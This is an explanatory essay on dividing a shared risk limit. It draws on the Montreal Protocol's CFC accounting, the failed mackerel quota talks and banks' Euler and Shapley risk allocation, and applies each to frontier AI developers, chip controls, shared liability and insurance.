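No world government exists to assign the United States and China shares of AI risk and punish either for exceeding its share. Governments have faced the same problem with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and with fish that swim between countries' waters, and in both cases they tried to divide a limit by agreement. They have almost eliminated the chemicals, but for over a decade their fleets have caught more mackerel in the north-east Atlantic than scientists advised.

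### How the Montreal Protocol counts

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam, destroy this ozone, as do the halons in some fire extinguishers. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of these chemicals each country may make and use. Its members, called parties, have tightened these limits several times.

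The treaty's common unit is ozone-depletion potential, which compares a kilogram of each chemical with a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-12 has a value of 1, CFC-113 a value of 0.8 and halon-1301 a value of 10. A country multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by that chemical's value and adds the results within each group of chemicals. It can use more of one CFC if it uses less of another in the same group, but it cannot make up for extra halons by cutting CFCs. Where scientists can give only a range of values for a chemical, the treaty uses the highest.

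The negotiators limited each country to a percentage of its own past use, rather than setting a world total in tonnes and arguing over fair shares. For the five main CFCs, richer countries could at first use no more than they had in 1986. The limit fell to 25 percent of that level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, apart from uses the parties agreed were essential. If every country cuts to 25 percent of its own baseline, their combined total also falls to 25 percent. The drawback is that the heaviest users keep the largest allowances until the limit reaches zero.

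Each country's use, which the treaty calls consumption, is:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose that in 1994 a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113, imports 2,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports 3,000 tonnes of CFC-11. In weighted tonnes, its calculated level of consumption is:

(10,000 × 1 + 5,000 × 0.8) + 2,000 × 1 − 3,000 × 1 = 13,000

If its 1986 level was 40,000, its 1994 limit is 10,000, and it is over that limit by 3,000. It could comply by making 3,000 fewer tonnes of CFC-11 or 3,750 fewer tonnes of CFC-113. A separate limit applies to its production.

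This formula counts each tonne once. One party's export is another's import, so trade between parties cancels out in the total, which equals what they produced. Exports to a country outside the treaty would not cancel out, so since 1993 parties have not been allowed to subtract them. If the 3,000 tonnes in the example went to a non-party, the exporter's consumption would be 16,000 tonnes.

### Why countries joined and stayed

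Developing countries used few of these chemicals in 1986, so a limit set as a percentage of that year's use would have allowed them very little. The treaty gave countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person ten extra years to comply with the CFC limits. It also let them use their average use from 1995 to 1997 as a baseline, up to 0.3 kilograms per person.

Richer countries pay into a Multilateral Fund that covers the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that the fund would need at least $1.23 billion for the next three years. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection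 cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

Countries that stayed out of the treaty faced trade restrictions. From 1990, parties could not import CFCs or halons from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export these chemicals to them. The parties also drew up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, that most parties would no longer buy from non-parties. A non-party could avoid these bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits. Countries also could not gain by joining late, because new members immediately take on the obligations of existing members of the same kind.

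The parties can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits apply to every party, including those that voted against them. This power is rare among states. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. A party that cannot accept the new limits can withdraw, but it has to give a year's notice.

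Enforcement is gentler. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a case of non-compliance can be raised by another party, the treaty's secretariat or the country itself. A committee of ten parties then looks for an "amicable solution", and it can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists the possible responses, which are assistance, cautions, and suspension of treaty rights such as trade and funding. The committee does question countries' figures. In 2025 it found that Armenia had not provided enough information to justify changing its baseline, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*.

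### How air samples exposed unreported CFC-11

By 2010 the parties had reported that they no longer produced CFC-11 for the uses the treaty controls. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but the leakage should have declined every year. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) describes how scientists found that total emissions were rising instead.

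Two networks of stations measure CFC-11 in remote places, where the air is well mixed. Scientists also know roughly how fast the gas breaks down, so they can calculate:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

The concentration fell by 0.8 percent a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.5 percent a year from 2014 to 2018. The amount destroyed each year had hardly changed, so emissions must have gone up. Scientists estimated emissions at 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, about 13,000 tonnes more than the average for 2002–2012. The difference in concentration between the two hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a source in the Northern Hemisphere.

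To find the source, researchers turned to stations close to industrial regions. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 whenever polluted air passed over them, and that the spikes grew after 2012. The researchers used weather data to simulate where that air had come from. The University of Bristol's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* identifies the area in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces as the main source.

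CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 60 percent of the global increase, give or take 40 percentage points. Several kinds of evidence suggested that factories were making new CFC-11. The air measurements could not identify the industry, but journalists and campaigners had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the gas, and the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

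Scientists reported the global increase in 2018. In 2019 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, and eastern China accounted for roughly 60 percent of the fall. By then unreported production had added 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes to the air, enough to delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by six months to three years.

Measuring the air gives the total directly, because the air contains every country's emissions, reported or not. Nobody therefore had to trust a government's report or enter a factory to discover that the total was too high. A regulator of aircraft or AI developers cannot check the figures in its files this way.

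The method took five years to reveal the increase, and few regions have stations downwind that could identify a source. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) concludes that the uncertainties are too large to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped.

Air measurements have also exposed a gap in the treaty, which does not limit feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the negotiators assumed only 0.5 percent of feedstocks would escape. The true figure is about 3.6 percent, and feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions and the tropics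 by about seven years, longer than the unreported CFC-11 did.

### How states share a fish stock

Fisheries show what can happen when states agree on a total but not on how to divide it. For mackerel in the north-east Atlantic, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises on the largest catch the stock can support. The governments whose waters the fish pass through then negotiate a total and try to agree on national shares. If they cannot agree on the shares, each sets its own quota.

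The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) regulates fishing in the region's international waters. Its members are the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, Russia, and Denmark on behalf of the Faroe Islands and Greenland. A member that objects to one of the commission's measures does not have to follow it, whereas a party to the Montreal Protocol must follow tighter limits even if it voted against them.

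The coastal states have often found it easier to agree on a total catch than on how to divide it. For 2025, they set the mackerel total at the 576,958 tonnes that ICES had advised but did not agree on shares, according to Baird Maritime's *North-East Atlantic coastal states reach agreement on mackerel, blue whiting and herring*. ICES later estimated that fleets would catch 755,143 tonnes that year (The Independent, *Mackerel fishing should be cut by 70% to prevent stock collapse*, 2025), which is 31 percent more than the agreed total. ICES also found that the states' separate quotas have led to catches averaging 39 percent above its advice (World Fishing, 2025), or about 1.39 T if T in the sum rule is the advised catch.

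Each state has a reason to behave this way. Suppose a country that takes a fifth of the catch leaves 10,000 tonnes of mackerel in the sea. It loses all 10,000 tonnes this year, but if those fish breed and later catches grow, other countries will take about four-fifths of the gain.

By 2025 the spawning stock had fallen to an estimated 2.74 million tonnes. That is below the critical limit, which *Mackerel Scomber scombrus*, from Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, gives as 3.07 million tonnes, the lowest level that has produced plenty of young fish in the past. ICES cut its recommended catch for 2026 by 70 percent. ICES (2025) attributes the cut both to overfishing and to a review that changed its view of the stock.

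The table shows how the advice and the total have changed. The 2024 figure comes from ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2023).

| Year | Catch ICES advised (tonnes) | Total the states set (tonnes) | Agreed shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 739,386 | about 740,000 | No |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 576,958 | No |
| 2026 | 174,357 | about 300,000 | No |
| 2027 | 352,938 | about 352,900 | No, as of October 2026 |

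For 2026, the states did not even follow the scientific advice on the total catch. At NEAFC's meeting in November 2025, members opposed a mackerel limit in line with that advice (Saving Seafood, 2025). Talks on how to divide the catch also failed in March 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *North Atlantic mackerel talks stall as overfishing fears clash with diplomacy*.

Russia then set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5 percent of the total, almost five times the share it held in 2004. In June the other NEAFC members voted to limit Russia to 1,495 tonnes in international waters and to stop their own ships from refuelling or taking fish from Russian vessels that exceeded the limit. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reports that Russia objected. The EU, the UK and Iceland also chose to apply the limit in their own waters and ports,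 and the EU turned some vessels away that summer, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

The European Commission, which proposed the measures, particularly blames Russia for the overfishing. But if Russia had caught nothing in 2026 and the others had kept to the remaining 77.5 percent of the total, they could still have caught about 233,000 tonnes, a third more than ICES advised.

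In autumn 2026, ICES doubled its recommended mackerel catch for 2027 because the spawning stock had risen back above the critical limit, according to Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*. The EU, Norway, the UK, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland met in London on 20–22 October and accepted that figure as the total. Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту* reports that they again failed to agree on shares and promised to resume talks as soon as possible. Before the 2025 season, they had also agreed on a total but not on shares.

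### Why did one agreement work better?

One common explanation is that industry could replace CFCs. DuPont, then the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986 and went on to sell replacements. A fishing fleet has no such alternative, so a smaller quota means less income. Replacements clearly made the ozone treaty cheaper to obey, but they are not the whole explanation. According to the NOAA assessment, many of them appeared because of the treaty, so negotiators could not have been sure of them in 1987. Factories in eastern China also began making CFC-11 again even though replacements for it were widely available.

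The trade bans probably helped bring countries into the ozone treaty, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the extra time and the money. The bans could work only if the treaty covered most of the market, so it could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had joined.

The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fish as sustainable for shops and restaurants, has withdrawn its certificate from every mackerel fishery in the region because the states have not agreed on shares, according to Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди*. This commercial penalty affects all the fleets but has not produced a deal. The port bans against Russia are too recent to judge. Even if they work, they put no pressure on the states that impose them, which together set quotas above the advice.

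Ease of detection only partly explains why some limits hold and others fail. Overfishing of mackerel was never a secret, because governments announce their quotas and ICES adds up the catches. Air measurements helped end the CFC-11 emissions, but only because the Chinese authorities then acted against producers. For HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty now also covers, measurement has not been enough. Scientists calculated from air samples that 17,200 tonnes escaped in 2019, while estimates based largely on countries' reports came to 2,200 tonnes. The parties were still discussing the discrepancy in November 2026.

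The treatment of newcomers explains more of the dispute. As the sea warms, mackerel move into different countries' waters. Iceland, for example, had almost no mackerel fishery until large numbers of the fish arrived in the late 2000s. Countries that have gained fish want shares based on where the fish are now, while those with a long history of fishing want shares based on past catches. Because the total is fixed, a larger share for one country leaves less for the others, and the dispute returns whenever the fish move.

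The ozone treaty persuaded newcomers to join by offering them time and money, and it could do so cheaply because no country's share of CFCs was permanent. Once the limit reached zero, every country's share was zero. This seems to be the most important difference between the two cases, although a limit of zero was acceptable only because substitutes existed.

A 2016 amendment to the treaty works more like a fishing quota. Under it, countries are reducing their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs, but they may keep using 15 or 20 percent of their baseline indefinitely. The baseline therefore permanently affects each country's allowance, and negotiators needed four different schedules to reach agreement. For one group of developing countries, the baseline depends on the years 2024 to 2026. If such a country uses an extra 300 units in one of those years, its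 three-year average rises by 100 and its permanent allowance by 15 units a year. Growing disputes over HFC baselines as the limits tighten would be good evidence that permanent shares are the real difficulty.

### Which of these features does frontier AI have?

Governments could apply the treaty's formula almost unchanged to AI chips. A country's "consumption" would be the chips it makes plus those it imports minus those it exports, with each chip weighted by how many operations it can perform per second. Since so few companies make advanced chips, inspectors could check the total of the national figures against the manufacturers' sales. This check would rely on the companies' records rather than on governments' reports.

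But such an agreement would divide up computing power, which is a poor measure of risk. Unlike a kilogram of CFC-11, which does about the same damage no matter who releases it or when, an operation on a chip does not carry a fixed amount of risk.

The total risk also cannot be measured with anything like an air sample. Years without a catastrophe would reveal little about whether countries were keeping to their shares, just as they reveal little about a single developer. Governments could count smaller incidents, but nobody knows how many of those correspond to a given chance of catastrophe.

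Substitutes exist for only some uses of frontier AI. A less capable model, or one with strict safeguards, may serve a company just as well for answering customers' questions. But a government that wants a military advantage, or a developer that wants to sell the best model on the market, has no obvious substitute for a model more capable than its rivals'. Developers could still come to support limits, as DuPont did, if they expected to earn more from safer models than from more capable ones.

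A ban on supplying chips could be a stronger trade penalty than those in the ozone treaty, because a country cannot quickly build its own advanced chip industry. But the United States would have to be the main enforcer, and most of the leading developers are American. The penalty would therefore be credible against a country with a small AI industry but much less credible against the United States, which has the largest. A ban also would not affect models with published weights.

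Newcomers would be at least as hard to satisfy as they are in the mackerel dispute. If each country's limit were a percentage of its computing power in 2026, the United States would keep most of the world's allowance, and countries that had only begun to invest would have good reason to refuse. If governments chose a future year instead, every country would have a reason to build as many data centres as possible before then.

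Extra time would be a riskier concession than it was for CFCs. A small country that kept using CFCs for ten more years added a little to a harm that builds up slowly, but a single developer given ten extra years could train a model that could cause a catastrophe on its own. Compensation might work better. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models could receive cheap access to other countries' models, much as the Multilateral Fund pays for replacement chemicals.

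States could avoid dividing a limit by agreeing to set it at zero for some activity, such as training above a certain size or publishing the weights of models that can help make biological weapons. Every country would then have the same share, newcomers would have no claim to a larger one, and inspectors would only have to detect violations, not estimate risk. Governments would have to be careful with exemptions, since the ozone negotiators exempted feedstocks, which seemed harmless at the time. But such a ban would not limit the total risk from the AI development it still allowed.

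## Can risk that does not add up be divided by marginal contribution?

Banks have long had to divide risks that do not add up. A bank's lending and trading units rarely all lose money at once, so the risk of the whole bank is less than the sum of its units' separate risks. To divide this total, economists assign each unit the risk it adds to the rest of the bank. With frontier AI, developers may instead make one another more dangerous, which would make the total risk greater than the sum of the risks assessed separately. A method that handled both cases would let an authority divide T without treating each developer as if it operated alone.

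### Why a bank is less risky than its parts

A risk measure summarizes a bank's possible profits and losses in one number. The bank uses that number to decide how much capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, to hold. One simple measure is the standard deviation, which shows how widely results spread around their average.

Suppose a bank has three units, A, B and C, each with a standard deviation of $10 million a year. A and B lend to similar companies, so their results have a correlation of 0.8. C's results are unrelated to the others'. The covariance of A and B, which measures how far they move together, is 0.8 × 10 × 10, or 80. The total is:

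√(10² + 10² + 10² + 2 × 80) = √460 ≈ 21.4

The separate risks sum to 30. They would equal the total only if all three units always rose and fell together.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent. If a bank simulates 1,000 equally likely years, its expected shortfall at that level is the average loss in the ten worst years. Tasche (2007) notes in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* that the expected shortfall of combined units is never greater than the sum of their separate figures.

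Some measures lack this property. Value at risk is the smallest loss that a bank has at most a chosen chance, such as 5 percent, of exceeding. If a loan has a 4 percent chance of losing $100 million, its value at risk is zero. Two such independent loans have a 7.84 percent chance of at least one loss, so their combined value at risk is $100 million.

### Euler's rule

A unit's marginal contribution is how fast the bank's total risk rises as that unit grows slightly. These contributions add up to the total if the risk measure is homogeneous, meaning that doubling every position doubles the risk. Standard deviation and expected shortfall are both homogeneous.

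Let R be the total risk when unit 1 is u1 times its present size, unit 2 is u2 times its present size, and so on. For any smooth, homogeneous measure, a theorem of the mathematician Leonhard Euler gives:

R = u1 × ∂R/∂u1 + u2 × ∂R/∂u2 + … + un × ∂R/∂un

The term ∂R/∂u1 is the rate at which the total rises as unit 1 grows and the others stay the same. At present sizes every u is 1, so each unit's share equals its own rate.

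For the standard deviation, R² is the variance of the bank's result, X. If unit 1's result is X1, differentiating R² with respect to u1 at present sizes gives:

2R × ∂R/∂u1 = 2 × cov(X1, X)

Unit 1's share is therefore cov(X1, X) ÷ R, its covariance with the total divided by the total's standard deviation. A's covariance with the total is 100 from its own variance plus 80 from its covariance with B, so its share is 180 ÷ 21.4, or 8.4. B's share is also 8.4. C's covariance with the total is just its own variance of 100, so its share is 100 ÷ 21.4, or 4.7. The three shares add up to 21.4, apart from rounding. C's share is a little over half of A's, although the two are equally risky by themselves.

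With expected shortfall, a unit's share is its average loss in the years that are worst for the whole bank. If the bank loses $50 million on average in those years, its units' shares might be $35 million, $20 million and −$5 million. The last share is negative because that unit makes money on average in those years. *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018) notes that units that hedge one another can receive negative shares this way.

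Euler's rule fails for measures that are not homogeneous. Variance, for example, quadruples when every position doubles, so the formula would give the three units shares that sum to 920 instead of 460. For measures that raise extreme losses to a higher power, *Capital allocation and tail central moments for the multivariate normal mean-variance mixture* (2026) restores homogeneity by taking the matching root.

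### The case for the rule

Tasche's main argument concerns profit. Suppose each of the three units earns an average of $1 million a year. The bank then earns $3 million on a risk of $21.4 million, a return of 14.0 percent. Each unit returns 10 percent on its separate risk, so all three look equally attractive. But A and B return 11.9 percent on their Euler shares and C returns 21.4 percent, which suggests that the bank should expand C.

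That is the right decision, because enlarging C by a tenth raises the bank's overall return to 14.1 percent, while enlarging A by a tenth lowers it to 13.9 percent. Tasche proves that, for smooth risk measures, any other set of shares would lead the bank to the wrong decision for some combination of unit earnings.

Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, argues from fairness instead. The bank saves capital by combining its units, and he asks how to divide that saving. *On a capital allocation principle coherent with the Solvency 2 standard formula* (2018) sets out three conditions for a fair division:

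- No group of units should have a combined share larger than its risk would be by itself.
- Units that add the same risk to every group should have equal shares.
- A unit with a certain return should reduce the required capital by exactly that return.

Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde (2019) describe Denault's solution as stable, because no unit or group of units would gain by withdrawing fully or in part. In the example, the shares of A and B sum to 16.8, less than the risk of 19.0 they would have if they left together. Denault recommends a rule from game theory, the Aumann-Shapley value, which matches Euler's rule when the risk measure is homogeneous.

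Some economists doubt that the rule suits large institutions. Tasche cites one critic who found it incompatible with decentralised risk management, and two others who concluded that insurers do not need to allocate capital at all.

### When a source is all or nothing

A bank can expand a unit by 1 percent, but an authority deciding whether to admit a developer needs to know how much risk the whole developer adds. The obvious approach is to compare total risk with and without the developer. The difference is called the developer's last-in contribution because the comparison treats the developer as the last to arrive.

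Last-in contributions generally do not sum to the total. Removing A from the bank lowers the risk from 21.4 to 14.1, so A's contribution is 7.3, and B's is the same. Removing C lowers the risk by only 2.5. The three contributions sum to 17.1, so the bank would be short of capital if it collected only that amount from its units.

When developers make one another more dangerous, the error is reversed, and their last-in contributions sum to more than the total risk. Suppose three developers each pose a risk of 1 alone, any two together pose a risk of 3, and all three pose a risk of 6. Removing any one lowers the risk from 6 to 3, so each has a last-in contribution of 3, and these sum to 9.

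The Shapley value, from the economist Lloyd Shapley, solves this by averaging over every order in which the developers could arrive. The first to arrive adds 1, the second adds 2 and the third adds 3. Each developer comes first, second and third equally often, so its share is:

(1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2

The shares sum to 6, the true total.

| What the authority or bank adds up | Bank (true total 21.4) | Developers (true total 6) |
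|---|---|---|
| Separate risks | 30 | 3 |
| Last-in contributions | 17.1 | 9 |
| Euler shares for the bank, Shapley shares for the developers | 21.4 | 6 |

*Comparison between Financial Theory and Cooperative Game Theory in Risk Capital Allocation* (Seog and Shin, 2009) also finds that the Shapley value works better than a with-and-without approach when an insurer adds an entire division.

The Shapley value also splits the risk from an interaction equally between the developers involved. Suppose only developers 1 and 2 affect each other, so the total for all three is 4. Developers 1 and 2 then get shares of 1.5 each, and developer 3 gets 1. The split is the same even if developer 1 started the race by rushing out a model and developer 2 only responded. This avoids a dispute about blame, but it assigns the more careful developer as much risk as the one that put it under pressure.

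Denault's stability argument also fails for these developers. A bank's units accept their shares because each would need more capital on its own. Here each developer has a share of 2 but a risk of 1 on its own, so every developer would prefer a separate assessment and the authority would have to impose the shares.

### Testing the methods on frontier AI

Both methods need a joint model, which estimates the total risk for different combinations and sizes of sources. The Shapley value needs an estimate for every possible group. Three developers form 7 groups, and ten form 1,023. The calculation is harder for banks, which may have millions of trades. Risk.net's *A conflict resolution strategy for capital allocation?* describes a shortcut that is about a thousand times faster because it samples orderings of trading books instead of individual trades.

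For AI, the obstacle would be estimating the risk, not computing time. The authority would have to estimate how dangerous the world would be if, say, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers, but analysts cannot yet model how even the existing developers affect one another. Shares of extreme losses are hard to estimate even with plentiful market data. Tasche reports a study in which estimates of Euler shares were very volatile for both expected shortfall and value at risk.

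Euler's rule also requires homogeneity, which AI risk may lack. Suppose each developer's own risk grows in proportion to its activity, and the interaction between two developers grows with the product of their activities. If all three developers in the example doubled their activity, their own risks would rise from 3 to 6 and their interactions from 3 to 12. The total would triple from 6 to 18, and Euler's formula at the original sizes would give shares that sum to 9, not 6. The Aumann-Shapley value can still divide the original 6 by averaging each developer's marginal contribution as all three grow together from zero, but the authority would have to know how total risk changes throughout that growth.

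An unsigned web guide, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Euler Allocation*, makes the more optimistic claim that the approach "directly transfers to AI safety". Its example divides an AI research organisation's risk budget of $10 million a year into $4 million for research, $4 million for engineering and $2 million for operations. But the guide does not calculate these amounts from marginal contributions, which is the difficult part. It also concedes that Anthropic's safety levels do not change smoothly enough for Euler's rule. A small gain in a model's ability usually leaves its level unchanged, but it can sometimes move the model up a whole level.

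Dividing risk by marginal contribution also requires someone who can see every position at once. A bank's head office can, and a developer's management could for its own models. No organisation has a comparable view of every developer's unreleased models, safeguards and plans.

Finally, holders must accept that their shares change when others act. Adding a fourth identical developer to the three in the example raises the number of interacting pairs from three to six, the total from 6 to 10, and each developer's Shapley share from 2 to 2.5, although the first three have changed nothing. If T is 6, each developer is now allowed only 1.5 and must cut its contribution by 40 percent. A bank's head office can order such a cut and compensate the unit's managers, but a developer that had designed its safeguards around a contribution of 2 would be over its limit because a competitor had entered.

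### How regulators charge the largest banks

Bank regulators face a similar problem when they look at risk across banks rather than within one. If a large bank fails, others that lent to it may fail too. Regulators could in principle calculate each bank's contribution to the risk of a financial crisis, but they use a points system instead.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the method. The Committee, which writes international standards for banks, scores each bank in five equally weighted categories:

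- size
- activity across borders
- interconnectedness, or how much it lends to, borrows from and otherwise owes other financial firms
- substitutability, or how hard it would be to replace its services, such as payments
- complexity

Most categories contain several indicators. For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3 percent of the total gets a score of 300. It averages the indicator scores in each category, with some adjustments for substitutability, and then averages the five category scores. A bank with category scores of 400, 500, 300, 200 and 600 has an overall score of 400.

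A score of 130 or more normally puts a bank on the list, and each further 100 points moves it up a bucket. The bank in the example would be in the third bucket, which requires extra capital equal to 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. If that total were €1 trillion, the bank would need another €20 billion of capital.

The 2026 list has 29 banks (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). JPMorgan has the highest surcharge, at 2.5 percent. Regulators try to keep a higher bucket, at 3.5 percent, empty to discourage banks from growing into it (Portfolio.hu, 2026, *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát*).

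The Committee chose indicators because they are fairly simple and cover many aspects of a bank's importance. It also considers them more robust than the available models. The indicators measure how much harm a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. The extra capital makes failure less likely at the banks whose failure would do the most harm.

The scores are still relative. The Basel Committee notes that when one bank corrects its data, every bank's score changes. For the same reason, if every bank in the sample doubled all its activities, no score would change, even though the financial system would be much larger. The surcharges therefore divide a burden among banks without limiting the total.

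The United States also uses a method with fixed coefficients, so growth across the whole industry can raise every bank's surcharge. Six US banks face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method, and the gap is the widest on record (Walker, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, 2026). Regulators have proposed updating the coefficients for inflation and economic growth, which could reduce capital at eight banks by 3.8 percent (Mondaq, *Loosening The Reins*, 2026). In December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its new surcharge rules (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

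### Which indicators could an AI authority use?

An authority could score AI developers in much the same way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, lists several figures that nobody systematically tracks. They include the share of agents that rely on the same three developers' models, the same cloud companies, or the same tools and data sources, and the amount of traffic between agents. The paper puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 percent, so a flaw in one company's model could quickly spread to many products.

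The table adapts some of these figures to the Basel categories and fills the gaps with other candidates.

| Basel category | Possible indicator for a developer | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Proportion of all agents that run on its models | A dangerous model with few users |
| Activity across borders | Proportion of its use outside its home country | Stolen copies |
| Interconnectedness | Proportion of agent-to-agent traffic that involves its models | Pressure on rivals to release models early |
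| Substitutability | Proportion of its customers with no backup from another developer | Flaws that several developers' models share |
| Complexity | Number of outside tools its agents can control | How well its safeguards work |

These indicators work best for accidents that spread through many users at once, such as a faulty update that disrupts payments. They work much less well for misuse, because a small developer whose model could help a terrorist make a pathogen might score close to zero. Basel can leave out the likelihood of failure because other capital rules already cover it, but no other rule limits the likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

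There would also have to be a consequence for a high score. Extra capital makes a bank less likely to fail. Extra money in a developer's account would help pay victims, but it would not make the developer's models less likely to cause harm.

### Charging developers for one another's catastrophes

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The proposal copies the US state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

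Suppose developer B causes $500 billion of damage and can pay $200 billion. If the formula gives its four rivals weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they pay $120 billion, $90 billion, $60 billion and $30 billion.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to model the interactions beforehand. Suppose that competition from A, the rival with the 40 percent weight, raises the yearly chance of this catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. The expected bill for B's rivals rises by $150 million a year, and A's share rises by $60 million, so A has a reason to ease the pressure. Friedman expects developers to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling AI models. He suggests an exemption from competition law so that they could do this without legal risk.

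But A would pay the same 40 percent even if it had done nothing to make B more dangerous. Because the formula is based on size rather than marginal contribution, a large and careful developer would pay more than a small and reckless one. The scheme would not stop A from rushing out a model if doing so earned it more than $60 million a year. Closer monitoring could also make developers less cautious, as information did in the race model.

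Friedman discusses moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the cost. His main remedy is to make rivals pay only after the developer responsible has run out of money. But he worries that this could destroy a company whose safety research the world needs, and considers alternatives such as loans to the company. He also points out that victims already bear the cost when a developer cannot pay, and that rivals are better placed than victims to object to recklessness. This is a good reply if rivals can find out what the developer is doing.

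The scheme also depends on courts finding somebody liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers' secrecy makes this difficult. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging, but quotes law professor Anat Lior, who thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances. The Future of Life Institute's *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes removing the need to prove fault.

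*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a different scheme, modelled on nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was at fault, but only up to a cap. Trout argues that without a cap, insurance premiums would be prohibitive. A cap makes the liability insurable, but it doesn't make the catastrophe smaller, and somebody else has to bear any loss above the cap.

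Even pooling every developer's money may not cover the damage. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Noema points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, or over a catastrophe that left no working courts. Developers would expect to pay nothing in those cases, so shared liability gives them no extra reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

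Insurance could make developers pay some of the cost of a catastrophe before it happens. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a compulsory scheme with a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the few large developers it covers. The insurer could inspect its members and charge riskier ones more. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says insurers currently limit their exposure by excluding large outages at AI developers and capping cover at tens of millions of dollars. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers lack data on how often losses happen and how large they are.

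Nuclear insurers also began with very little data, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that by the 1970s they were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy, and credits this partly to their engineers and on-site inspections. A mutual insurer that inspected every large AI developer would come closer than any existing body to seeing the whole risk, as a bank's head office does when it sees all the bank's positions. Each developer would have to let an organisation that its competitors partly own inspect its unreleased models.

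## Can a limit be shared out when nobody knows how large it should be?

A bank's head office divides a total it has already estimated, but fisheries managers have to divide one they can never know exactly, because nobody can count the fish in an ocean and the number changes every year. One solution is to agree in advance on each country's percentage of the catch and on a harvest control rule, which turns survey data on a fish stock into a permitted catch. The total then changes with the data, and countries don't have to renegotiate it.

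### Cutting the catch as a stock shrinks

ICES, the scientific body that advises on mackerel, measures fishing pressure as a rate, F. If nothing else killed the fish, an F of 0.25 would remove about 22 percent of them in a year. For well-studied stocks, the standard ICES rule keeps F at a target rate as long as the stock is above a trigger size. Below the trigger, it cuts F in proportion:

F = target rate × stock ÷ trigger

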